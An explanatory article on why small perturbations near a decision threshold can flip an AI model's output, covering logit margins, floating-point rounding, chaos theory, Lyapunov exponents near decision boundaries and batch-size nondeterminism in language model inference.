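# Why small changes near a decision threshold can flip an AI system's output

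## How an AI system turns continuous scores into discrete decisions

Many AI systems have to return one answer from a list. A spam filter blocks a message or lets it through, a lending model approves or refuses a loan, and a chatbot chooses one next word. The system first computes scores, which are numbers that can take almost any value, and then applies a simple rule to turn them into an output. Usually the rule picks the option with the largest score or checks whether a single score reaches a fixed value, called the decision threshold.

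That rule discards most of the information in the scores. The system approves both a loan applicant who scores far above the threshold and one who barely reaches it, but refuses one who falls just below it. So near a threshold, a tiny change in a score can change the output. The change can come from the input, as when a camera captures the same scene a moment later, or from the arithmetic, because computers round almost every number they handle. Any such small change in the input or the arithmetic is called a perturbation, and a change of output that it causes is called a flip. Flips matter to engineers who want to repeat a test and to people affected by a decision that a rounding error could have reversed.

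### Logits, probabilities and margins

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with constants adjusted during training. The last step produces one number per label, called a logit. Suppose a photo classifier with three labels computes logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.0 for "fox". It outputs "cat" because that label has the largest logit.

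Software often converts logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For the photo, the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for fox. These are rescaled scores, and the formula doesn't guarantee that two thirds of such photos really show cats. Softmax never changes the order of the options, so a program that only picks the highest-scoring option can skip it. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

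The most important difference here is the margin, the gap between the best and second-best logits. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A margin of m nats makes the first option e^m times as probable as the second. The photo has a margin of 1 nat, so "cat" is about 2.7 times as probable as "dog". At 3 nats the ratio would be about 20, and at 0.01 nats the two options would be almost equally probable.

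With only two options, picking the larger logit is the same as picking the first option when its probability exceeds 50%. An organization can use a different threshold. For example, a bank might approve a loan only if its model gives repayment a probability of at least 80%, which requires the logit for "repays" to exceed the logit for "defaults" by at least 1.39 nats (the natural logarithm of 4). The applicants at risk of a flip are those near 80%, even though their two logits are about 1.39 nats apart. The risk depends on the distance to the threshold in use, which equals the margin between the logits only when the system picks the option with the largest score.

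Every possible photo is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The photos whose top scores are exactly tied form a surface in that space, called the decision boundary. The margin measures how far a photo's scores are from a tie, not how far the photo is from the boundary. If the logits change steeply as the pixels change, a photo with a large margin can still be very close to one that gets a different label.

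### A language model makes the comparison at every token

A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates a single step with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%, and the margin between the top two logits is 0.3 nats.

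If the program outputs "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "the" now gets 77%, and the program adds it too. The program repeats this until the reply is complete, so a reply of a thousand tokens contains a thousand comparisons. A flipped token becomes part of the input for every later comparison, whereas a flipped label in a photo classifier doesn't affect the next photo.

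Programs choose a token in two main ways. The first, sampling, draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. Before softmax, the program divides every logit by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0.5, the share of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it reaches 95%. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. The second way, greedy decoding, always takes the token with the largest logit. It corresponds to this limit and is usually called "temperature 0".

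Greedy decoding skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest score. A small error can still change the result when the top scores are close. Dividing all logits by a small number doesn't prevent this, because it enlarges the margin and any error in the margin by the same factor. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that multiplying the logits by a constant before the comparison had no effect on how often two versions of a computation agreed. Sampling has thresholds too. The program typically draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it, so a slight shift in the shares can change the token even if the random number stays the same.

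Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding "will always result in generating exactly the same string" if the context and the model are identical. This is true of the mathematical function they describe, but a running service evaluates that function with rounded numbers on machines that many users share. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in a 2025 version of its documentation that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Customers may not be able to request greedy decoding on some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

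### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a simplified decimal format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format stores it as 1250, losing the remaining 3.4.

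Three number formats matter for language models. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, which halves the memory. FP16 and BF16 divide their bits differently, so BF16 covers about the same range of sizes as FP32 but keeps fewer significant digits than FP16. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show the loss of precision in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by storing the number 1.00012 in each format.

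| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between neighboring numbers just above 1 | Gap between neighboring numbers from 16 to 32 | Stored value of 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | 1.00012004 |

The gap between neighboring values doubles at every power of two because the number of significant digits is fixed. Logits often fall where the gap is already wide. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) found that the BF16 logits of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, are spaced 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. Two logits in that range are therefore either tied or at least 0.125 nats apart. The size of the errors also depends on the format. Across six model families, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Sindiramutty, 2026) measured perturbations 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192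 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios match the differences in fraction bits, which are 3 bits (2³ = 8) and 13 bits (2¹³ = 8,192).

Rounding makes outputs vary when the order of the additions changes, since a computer that rounds the same sum in the same way gets the same result each time. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). One example uses three numbers from Yuan and colleagues, a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1.0, added in BF16, where the next number after 1.0 is 1.0078 and the midpoint between the two is 1.0039.

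- (a + b) + c: the first step gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is past the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078.
- a + (b + c): the first step gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0 again.

Each small number is lost to rounding when added to 1.0 separately, but their sum is large enough to change the result. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but Yuan and colleagues also show that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives FP32 totals with different last digits. More terms allow more possible totals. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all within a ten-quadrillionth of zero.

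Computing a logit takes many sums, often with thousands of terms each. The chip splits these sums among its processing units and combines the partial results. The split can depend on things unrelated to the user's text, such as how many other requests the server is handling.

### The same change at a near-tie and in a clear case

The earlier photo has logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. A second photo has logits of 2.00 for cat, 1.99 for dog and 0.00 for fox. A perturbation then raises the dog logit by 0.02 in both.

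In the first photo, the dog logit becomes 1.02. The probability of "cat" falls from 66.5% to 66.2%, and the label stays the same. In the second photo, the dog logit becomes 2.01 and overtakes the cat logit. Each probability moves by half a percentage point, from 47.1% to 46.6% for cat and from 46.6% to 47.1% for dog, and the label changes from "cat" to "dog". In general, the top two options trade places when the perturbation raises the second logit relative to the first by more than the margin.

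Real models produce near-ties of this kind. Yuan and colleagues ran a model twice on the same question with greedy decoding in BF16, under different hardware or batch settings, and compared the probabilities at the first token where the answers differed. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The first pair differs by 0.125 nats, which is one BF16 rounding step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second pair is tied to within 0.01 percentage points. One such step would be enough to explain the difference between the runs.

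At most tokens, the same step of 0.125 nats doesn't change which token is chosen. In the outputs that Khan and R examined, the median margin was 3.12 nats, which makes the top token about 23 times as probable as the second. Reducing that margin by one step still leaves it 20 times as probable. Du and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they ran another small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on arithmetic problems in BF16 and again in FP16. The median margin was about 0.00001 nats where the two outputs diverged and about 5.9 nats at matched steps in outputs that agreed.

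### Determinism, reproducibility, robustness and predictability

People use the word "deterministic" loosely for several properties, though a system can have some of them without the others. In the strict sense, a system is deterministic if the same input and the same computation always give the same output. It is reproducible if other people can obtain that output again. It is robust at a given input if nearby inputs give the same output, and it is predictable if someone can work out its output without running it.

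The small Qwen model was deterministic on Khan and R's machine. When they reran 60 prompts with greedy decoding, all 60 outputs matched the originals. Padding the prompts with filler that the model is built to ignore would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but it changed 68% of 150 outputs. Someone whose software pads prompts would therefore often fail to reproduce the original text, even though neither setup involves any randomness. Du and colleagues similarly found that repeated runs matched to the last bit within BF16 and within FP16, but that results often differed between the two number formats.

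Whether a system is deterministic also depends on what counts as the input. Thinking Machines point out that a server can be deterministic, always giving the same outputs for the same full set of requests, while each user sees varying answers because the requests from other users change.

A rule can be deterministic, reproducible and predictable without being robust for every input. If a bank approves every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more, the same score always gets the same result, and applicants can work out that result for themselves. The rule is robust to small changes in score for an applicant at 750, but not for one at 600, who would be refused with one point less.

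Perfectly repeatable arithmetic would not by itself make an AI system robust or predictable. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint, are an extreme example. A file has the same fingerprint on every correctly working computer, but changing one letter scrambles the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to predict the new one without computing it. Conversely, an output can be predictable even when the arithmetic varies. If a user asks a chatbot on a busy server for the capital of France, the last digits of the logits may differ from one request to the next, but the margin in favor of "Paris" is presumably so wide that anyone can predict the answer.

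## Sensitive dependence, chaos and the stretching of inputs near a boundary

A rounding error in the last digits of a logit is much smaller than most margins, so on its own it can flip an output only at a near-tie. It matters more if later steps of the computation enlarge it. The mathematics of such growth comes from the study of dynamical systems, which are rules that turn a current state into the next one. The state can be the weather, a planet's position or the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network passes to the next.

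### Sensitive dependence and chaos

A dynamical system has sensitive dependence if small differences at the start become large later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Chaos* (2008) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it whose paths eventually end up some fixed distance away. In the strong form, almost all nearby starting points separate exponentially, so the gap grows by about the same factor in every unit of time. A gap that grows by the same amount in every unit of time satisfies only the weak form.

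In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially, but the motion stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. Exponential separation alone isn't enough. If a rule multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step, the gap between two starting values grows by 10% per step, but both values run off towards infinity and are easy to predict. Nearby states can keep separating inside a limited space only if something folds them back, as a baker stretches dough and folds it over. Two raisins that start side by side soon lie in different parts of the dough, though the dough is no bigger.

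Chaos in this sense is deterministic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the subject famous in 1963 with a simplified weather model that had sensitive dependence and motion that did not repeat. Chaos still has no agreed definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians and scientists tend to prefer different definitions, and all the standard ones have counterexamples. A common working description is bounded, aperiodic, deterministic motion in which nearby states separate exponentially on average.

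The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. If two states start a very small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after time t is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt).

A positive λ means that small gaps grow, and a negative λ means that they shrink.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The formula for the gap leads directly to a limit on prediction. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state to within an error δ₀ and can tolerate a final error of Δ. The forecast stops being useful when δ₀ · e^(λt) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the forecast horizon:

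t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Making the starting data ten times more accurate extends the prediction time by only ln(10)/λ, no matter how accurate the data already were.

The standard small example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by r · x · (1 − x). At r = 4 we can work out its exponent by hand. If we write x as sin²(πθ), the double-angle formula turns 4x(1 − x) into sin²(2πθ), so one step of the map doubles θ. Since sin²(πθ) repeats whenever θ increases by 1, only the part of θ after the decimal point matters. The doubling is the stretch, and dropping the whole-number part is the fold. A small gap in θ doubles at every step, and a factor of 2 per step is e^(ln 2), so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

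With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2 = 23.03/0.693, or about 33 steps. Reducing the starting error by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹⁶, extends the horizon only to about 53 steps. Each step uses up one binary digit of the starting value, because doubling θ moves all its binary digits one place to the left and the map drops the first. An error of 2⁻⁷, the BF16 rounding step just above 1, therefore grows to fill the whole range after about 7 steps, and the corresponding FP32 error after about 23.

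The growth is regular only on average. The following table shows two runs of the map that start 0.001 apart.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
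| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

After eight steps the gap is 0.27, close to the 0.256 that eight exact doublings would give. But it shrinks by more than two thirds at the third step, because the map is nearly flat around 0.5 and brings nearby values closer together. The gap can't grow much beyond its value in the last row, since both numbers have to stay between 0 and 1.

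So λ is an average over a long run, and it describes only errors small enough to keep growing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against applying it too freely to real systems, where errors are never infinitely small and runs are never infinitely long. An exponential will fit almost any rising curve of errors for a while, so a good fit doesn't establish chaos. A chaotic system can also be predictable over short periods. The weather is chaotic, for example, but a forecast for tomorrow is still useful.

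### Growth, steepness and jumps

A small difference can become a large one without chaos. If a program multiplies its input by 1,000, two inputs that differ by 0.000001 give outputs that differ by 0.001. This response is steep but smooth. Halving the difference between the inputs halves the difference between the outputs, so a small enough input error always gives an acceptably small output error.

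If one loan applicant scores just above a bank's threshold and another just below, moving both scores ten times closer to the threshold still leaves one applicant approved and the other rejected.

Exponential growth describes how the response changes with the number of steps. A rule that doubles small gaps at each step multiplies them by 1,024 after ten steps, and someone who sees only the input and the final output can't distinguish this from a single multiplication by 1,024. The difference appears when the rule keeps running, because the factor reaches about a million after 20 steps and about a billion after 30. A neural network with a fixed number of smooth layers is always a smooth function, though it may be a very steep one. The usual definitions of chaos assume unlimited time, which such a network doesn't have, so calling it chaotic is a claim about how fast small gaps grow per layer.

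A classifier's layers stretch or shrink an input perturbation before it reaches the logits, and the final comparison of the logits determines whether the output flips. If the margin changes by at most s nats per unit of change in the input, a perturbation of size ε can move the margin by at most s · ε, so it can cause a flip only if s · ε is at least as large as the margin. A language model repeats this process at every token and feeds the chosen token back in, so claims that language models are chaotic concern the text they generate as well as their layers.

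### Buridan's Principle

Physical devices can't easily produce a true jump. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote about this limit in *Buridan's Principle* (1984). The title refers to a medieval puzzle about a donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one. Lamport turned the puzzle into a short mathematical argument with four premises.

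1. The donkey can start at any point x on the line between the bales, which are at positions 0 and 1.
2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there.
3. The donkey's position at any later time is a continuous function of its starting point, so a slight enough shift of the start shifts the later position only slightly.
4. The donkey has to reach a bale before some deadline, after which it starves.

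For a fixed deadline, the donkey's position when time runs out is a continuous function of its starting point x. That position is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. Because a continuous function can't skip values, some starts in between must leave the donkey between the bales at the deadline. By continuity again, this is true of a whole range of starts. A later deadline can narrow the range but can't remove it. Lamport concludes more generally that no continuous mechanism can always make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a fixed time. The mechanism must either allow in-between outcomes or sometimes take longer to decide.

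Two proposed ways around the argument, a special rule for hard cases and random noise, don't avoid the problem. A driver could follow a rule of always stopping at a railway crossing when unable to decide whether there is time to cross, but would then have the same problem deciding whether the case is a hard one. Noise seems to help because no one can balance a ball on a knife edge while the table shakes. Lamport replies that random vibrations make it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose but don't prevent an accident, because they are as likely to push a randomly placed ball onto the edge as off it.

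The argument then depends on the third premise, continuity. Well-behaved differential equations have this property, and physicists have generally required it of their theories, but no experiment of finite precision can confirm it. For the same reason, no experiment can show that a decision would take forever, and Lamport concludes only that decisions may in rare cases take much longer than expected.

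Computer engineers met the problem in practice. A processor has to check at each instruction whether an outside device has signaled for attention, and the signal can arrive during the check. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", the wire may then be at 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport reports that engineers long refused to believe their circuits could do this, and that some early machines probably failed once or twice a week because of it. The solution is to wait a little before using the answer. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with the waiting time. The horizon formula suggests why. If the voltage moves away from the balance point exponentially, only a signal that began exponentially close to balance can still be near it later. Sensitive dependence helps here because it moves the circuit toward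 a definite 0 or 1.

Comparing two logits in a computer's memory is different because each bit is stored as a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the processor doesn't read it while it is changing. The comparison therefore has no continuous input, and it finishes on schedule even when the logits are tied because the program has a rule for ties. Lamport places the remaining risk where a computer meets the outside world, for example when it converts a video signal into numbers. An AI system therefore always chooses between "cat" and "dog" in time, unlike a driver who hesitates at a changing traffic light, but this means two almost identical sets of logits can get opposite answers.

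### Boundaries that are not smooth

How many inputs are at risk of a flip depends on the shape of the boundary as well as the size of the perturbation. The theory of this also comes from physics. Many systems can settle into one of several final states, as a roulette ball settles into one of the pockets. Physicists call these final states attractors, and the set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin. The boundary between two basins corresponds to a classifier's decision boundary.

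If the boundary is a smooth curve and the starting point is known to within ε, the uncertain starts are those in a strip of width 2ε along the curve. Halving ε halves the strip. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly require far more accurate starting data than this, and they defined an exponent to measure the difficulty. The fraction f of starting points whose final state is uncertain follows the rule

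f(ε) ∝ ε^α,

where α, the uncertainty exponent, is 1 for a smooth boundary and smaller for a fractal one. A fractal boundary has structure at every scale, so that magnifying a piece of it reveals more folds or stripes and never a simple line. The exponent equals the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the boundary, which for a fractal is usually not a whole number.

Suppose that 10% of starting points are uncertain, and an engineer makes the measurements ten times as precise. With α = 1, the uncertain share falls to 1%. With α = 0.1, it falls by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, to 7.9%. Reaching 1% would then require measurements ten billion times as precise as the original ones.

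Repeated stretching and folding can produce such a boundary. Suppose a rectangle of starting points is divided into seven vertical stripes of equal width. After one step, the points in stripes 1 and 5 have gone to the left attractor and those in stripes 3 and 7 to the right one. The points in stripes 2, 4 and 6 have reached neither, and the dynamics has stretched each of these stripes across the full width of the rectangle. At the next step, each of them splits into seven again. After n steps, the points that have reached neither attractor make up a share of (3/7)^n, in stripes whose original width was (1/7)^n. If the starting point is known only to within ε = (1/7)^n, we can't tell which way any of these points will go. Since 3/7 is about (1/7)^0.44, the uncertain share is about ε^0.44. Ten times the precision would still leave 37% of the uncertain cases uncertain.

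McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. A classifier with a fixed number of smooth layers is not expected to have a truly fractal boundary, because creating structure at every scale takes unlimited repetition. Under enough magnification, its boundary normally looks smooth and α returns to 1. The boundary may still be heavily wrinkled at coarser scales, and then making perturbations smaller would at first reduce flips less than proportionally. Measuring α is simple in principle. A tester shifts many inputs by ε, records the share of outputs that change, repeats this for several values of ε, and plots the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of ε. The slope of the line is α.

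### Layers as time steps

A network that processes an input layer by layer is a dynamical system in which depth plays the role of time. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the second turns that list into another, and so on. Two slightly different inputs follow slightly different paths, and one can measure how fast these separate with depth.

The tool for this is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. For a given input, the Jacobian is the table of how much each number in a later layer changes per unit of change in each number of the input. Its largest singular value, σ, is the greatest factor by which it stretches any small perturbation. After k layers, the exponent is

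λ = (1/k) · ln σ.

If 16 layers stretch a perturbation by a total factor of 1,000, the exponent is ln(1,000)/16, or about 0.43 per layer. The exponent depends on the input, since the same network can stretch small changes to one photo and compress small changes to another.

The first theories of this kind covered untrained networks, whose weights are random. In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues connected depth with what they called transient chaos and argued that a network's ability to untangle complicated data grows exponentially with the number of layers. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues studied how depth and the choice of starting weights affect whether a network can be trained. In the limit of very wide layers, the exponent has the same sign as log(G · N · σ_w²), where N is the number of neurons per layer, σ_w² is the variance of the random weights and G is a constant that depends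 on the type of neuron. If the product is above 1, perturbations grow from layer to layer, and if it is below 1, they die out. Training works best when the product is near 1, because the signals that adjust the weights then neither explode nor vanish. These results don't involve decision boundaries, because an untrained network hasn't learned any classes.

### Ridges along decision boundaries

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) studied the exponents of trained networks in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*. They generated 40,000 points in a plane, labeled them by which side of a circular boundary they lay on, and trained networks of various widths and depths to at least 98% accuracy. Then they computed the largest exponent at each point of the plane. In narrow, deep networks, the high values formed ridges that followed the circle. These networks pulled neighboring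 points apart along the ridge, most strongly in the direction across the boundary, and drew points of the same class together on either side.

More layers made the ridges sharper, but the total stretching on them leveled off with depth. Storm and colleagues attribute this to training. The network has to give clearly different outputs to the closest training points on opposite sides of the circle, and once it stretches enough to do that, more stretching doesn't help. Training also moved the exponents towards zero on average, whether the initial weights had made the network expand or compress its inputs. The stretching is concentrated where the task requires a distinction, unlike in a chaotic system, where errors grow regardless of the system's purpose.

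Width had the opposite effect to depth. As the layers got wider, the ridges faded and disappeared, though the networks still classified well. A very wide layer can spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the last layer can separate the classes with a simple cut, so the earlier layers need to learn little. To test this, Storm and colleagues froze the hidden layers at random values and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the network got wider, although full training still did better. So a network's output can flip at a decision boundary even when its hidden layers contain no ridge.

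The same group then trained a network on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that researchers often use for small tests. The network had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each and reached 98.88% accuracy. Typical examples of each digit had very small or even negative exponents, while higher exponents appeared between the clusters of digits. Test images with higher exponents were misclassified more often and produced more uncertainty across ten networks that differed only in their initial weights. When the researchers altered an image of a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell after it crossed. These are correlations in a small network on an easy task, but they agree with the pictures for two-dimensional inputs.

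Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, studied neural ODEs, which are networks with continuous depth. A neural ODE moves each input along a path set by a learned differential equation, and a final layer assigns the class based on where the path ends. The task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. In both designs they tried, a ridge of high Lyapunov exponents followed the decision boundary, but not exactly, because the exponents leave out the final layer, which also helps determine the boundary.

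Kuehn and Wöhrer then penalized high exponents during training. When the penalty covered the whole path, the classification hardly changed, because the final layer compensated for the weaker stretching by rescaling it. When the penalty covered only the early part of the path, the strip of low-confidence inputs around the boundary became wider. They regard this as a gain in robustness, since an attacker who pushes an input across the boundary is more likely to land where the model's confidence is visibly low. Their evidence is maps of two-dimensional examples. They also note that a positive finite-time exponent suggests chaos but does not prove it.

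Flattening a network's response near the boundary can expose more inputs to flips caused by rounding. Suppose rounding can change the margin by 0.01 nats. If the margin grows by 4 nats per unit of distance from the boundary, rounding can flip only the inputs within 0.0025 units of it. If the margin grows by 1 nat per unit, the range is 0.01 units, and four times as many inputs are at risk. But flattening may also reduce the rounding error that reaches the logits, so the net effect isn't obvious.

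### The same boundary with and without a ridge

It would be convenient if engineers could find flip-prone inputs by looking for high exponents. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when this is possible and proved that it often isn't. Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with the same variance. The best possible boundary is the line halfway between the two centers. Let r be the distance from that line, counted as negative on one side, and let c be the distance between the centers divided by the variance. An ideally trained network then gives the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−cr)). The factor by which it stretches small perturbations, measured at this probability, is the slope of the curve:

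(c/4) · sech²(cr/2).

The function sech is 1 divided by the hyperbolic cosine. It is bell-shaped, equals 1 at zero and falls quickly on both sides. The next table uses c = 4, which is the value when, for example, the variance is 1 and the centers are 4 units apart.

| Distance from the boundary | Probability of the second class | Stretching at the probability | Logit difference | Stretching at the logit |
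|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.001 | 8 | 4 |

Sensitivity to the input has a clear ridge along the boundary when measured at the probability, but not when measured one step earlier, at the logit. This follows from the formula for a Gaussian. In one dimension, with centers at −2 and +2 and a variance of 1, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is ((x + 2)² − (x − 2)²)/2, which simplifies to 4x, a straight line with the same slope everywhere. Training with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers and language models, pushes a network's logits toward exactly this logarithm. The ridge comes entirely from the conversion to probabilities, which squeezes differences between large logits into the narrow range just below 100%.

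Greedy decoding can compare logits without converting them to probabilities. In this model, that comparison is no more sensitive at the boundary than anywhere else. An error of 0.01 nats flips the output at the boundary because the margin there is zero, while an input one unit away has a margin of 4 nats and is safe from an error that small. How often real models come that close to a tie has to be measured.

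The training objective also matters. If a network instead learns by minimizing the squared distance between its raw output and a target of −1 or +1, the ideal output is tanh(cr/2), an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. The boundary is the same as before, but the raw output now has a ridge. Storm and colleagues, for their networks on the circle, and Kuehn and Wöhrer all used squared error, so their ridges don't show what a network trained with cross-entropy would do.

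With three or more classes, the stretching can be smaller on a boundary than just to either side of it. Panahi and colleagues considered three classes that form Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. At a point on the boundary between the first two classes, the probabilities are a, a and 1 − 2a, with a between one third (where all three classes tie) and one half. They proved that the stretching at the probabilities is greater on the boundary than just to either side when a exceeds about 0.379, and smaller when a is below that value.

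Conversion to probabilities stretches most when two options share all the probability equally. A tie of 45%, 45% and 10% is already close to that split. A small step towards the first class changes the probabilities to about 58%, 32% and 10%, which is less even, and the stretching falls by 7%. At a tie of 35%, 35% and 30%, the same step gives about 46%, 25% and 29%. This is closer to a two-way split between the first and third classes, so the stretching rises by 7%. When Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on 21,000 points from three such clouds, it had the predicted valley at a = 0.35 and the predicted ridge at a = 0.40.

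The link between stretching and the boundary is even weaker in the hidden layers, because a network can stretch its inputs in directions that the output ignores. In one constructed example, the hidden layer has two numbers and the output uses only the first. On the boundary, the total stretching is 1.01, nearly all of it in the first number. One unit away, the total rises to 2.04, but the part that reaches the output drops to 0.42. Searching this hidden layer for high exponents would therefore lead someone away from the boundary.

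Panahi and colleagues found something similar in a small network they trained with cross-entropy to separate two crescents. They compared each of 4,813 test points with the nearest point on the boundary. At 924 of the test points (19%), the hidden layers stretched inputs more than they did at the nearest boundary point. Additional training with a penalty on useless stretching reduced that number to 6 and left accuracy at about 97%. They also report that the median estimated distance to a flip rose from 0.95 to 2.18. But that estimate divides the logit by its local slope, so it goes up when training flattens the logit far from the boundary, even if the boundary doesn't move. The additional training also included a term meant to keep the boundary in place.

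## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same model can still produce different texts from the same prompt. This usually happens because the computer adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

### How the order of addition changes

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. A server usually groups requests from many users into a batch and runs the network on all of them together. This saves time because the chip can fetch the model's constants from memory once and use them for every request. The number of requests in the batch is the batch size.

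Each operation on the chip runs as a small program called a kernel. Thinking Machines describe how the batch size affects the order in which a kernel adds numbers. Suppose a GPU has four cores, and each request needs one long sum. With four requests in the batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With one request, that approach would leave three cores idle, so a fast kernel splits the sum into four parts, one per core, and adds the partial results at the end. The kernel therefore adds the same numbers in a different order.

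Three operations in a language model contain such sums: normalization, which rescales a list of numbers; matrix multiplication; and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. For a small matrix multiplication, the software may also select a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in a different order. Attention sums over all the earlier tokens, and a typical kernel divides them into enough pieces to keep the cores busy. A text of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and stay in one piece on a busy one.

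To demonstrate the effect, Thinking Machines multiplied a table of 2,048 rows by a second table, then multiplied the first row alone by the same table. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is this large because the test adds 4,096 products of up to a million each, which largely cancel out while their rounding errors remain. In a language model, the differences usually affect only the last digits of the logits.

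The order also depends on the chip and on the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small Qwen model in BF16 on an NVIDIA GPU and compared each text's margins when the text was processed alone and in a batch. With texts of 384 tokens, about 54% of the margins changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in a batch of 32. With 512 tokens, none changed at any batch size tested, so a tester who used only that length would wrongly conclude that this setup always gives the same results. On an Apple chip, the same kind of operation gave identical bits in every case they checked, so floating-point arithmetic doesn't by itself make results depend on batch size.

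### Thread timing and server load

People often attribute chatbots' varying answers to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, which programmers call an atomic add, the order of addition varies by chance. In a September 2025 essay for Thinking Machines, Horace He argues that this happens in some GPU programs but isn't why chatbots' answers vary.

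Multiplying the same two tables of BF16 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, even though the calculation uses many cores and a lot of rounding. This is because the forward pass, which computes the logits from the prompt, normally contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to have its own. When a kernel does have to split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

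The same batch gives the same logits, but batch size changes with the server's load. Thinking Machines conclude that varying batch size is the main reason nearly all commercial services give varying answers at temperature 0. They add that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

One passage they quote as an example of the timing explanation comes from Yuan and colleagues. Both groups agree that a changed order of addition causes the flips, and they disagree only about what changes the order.

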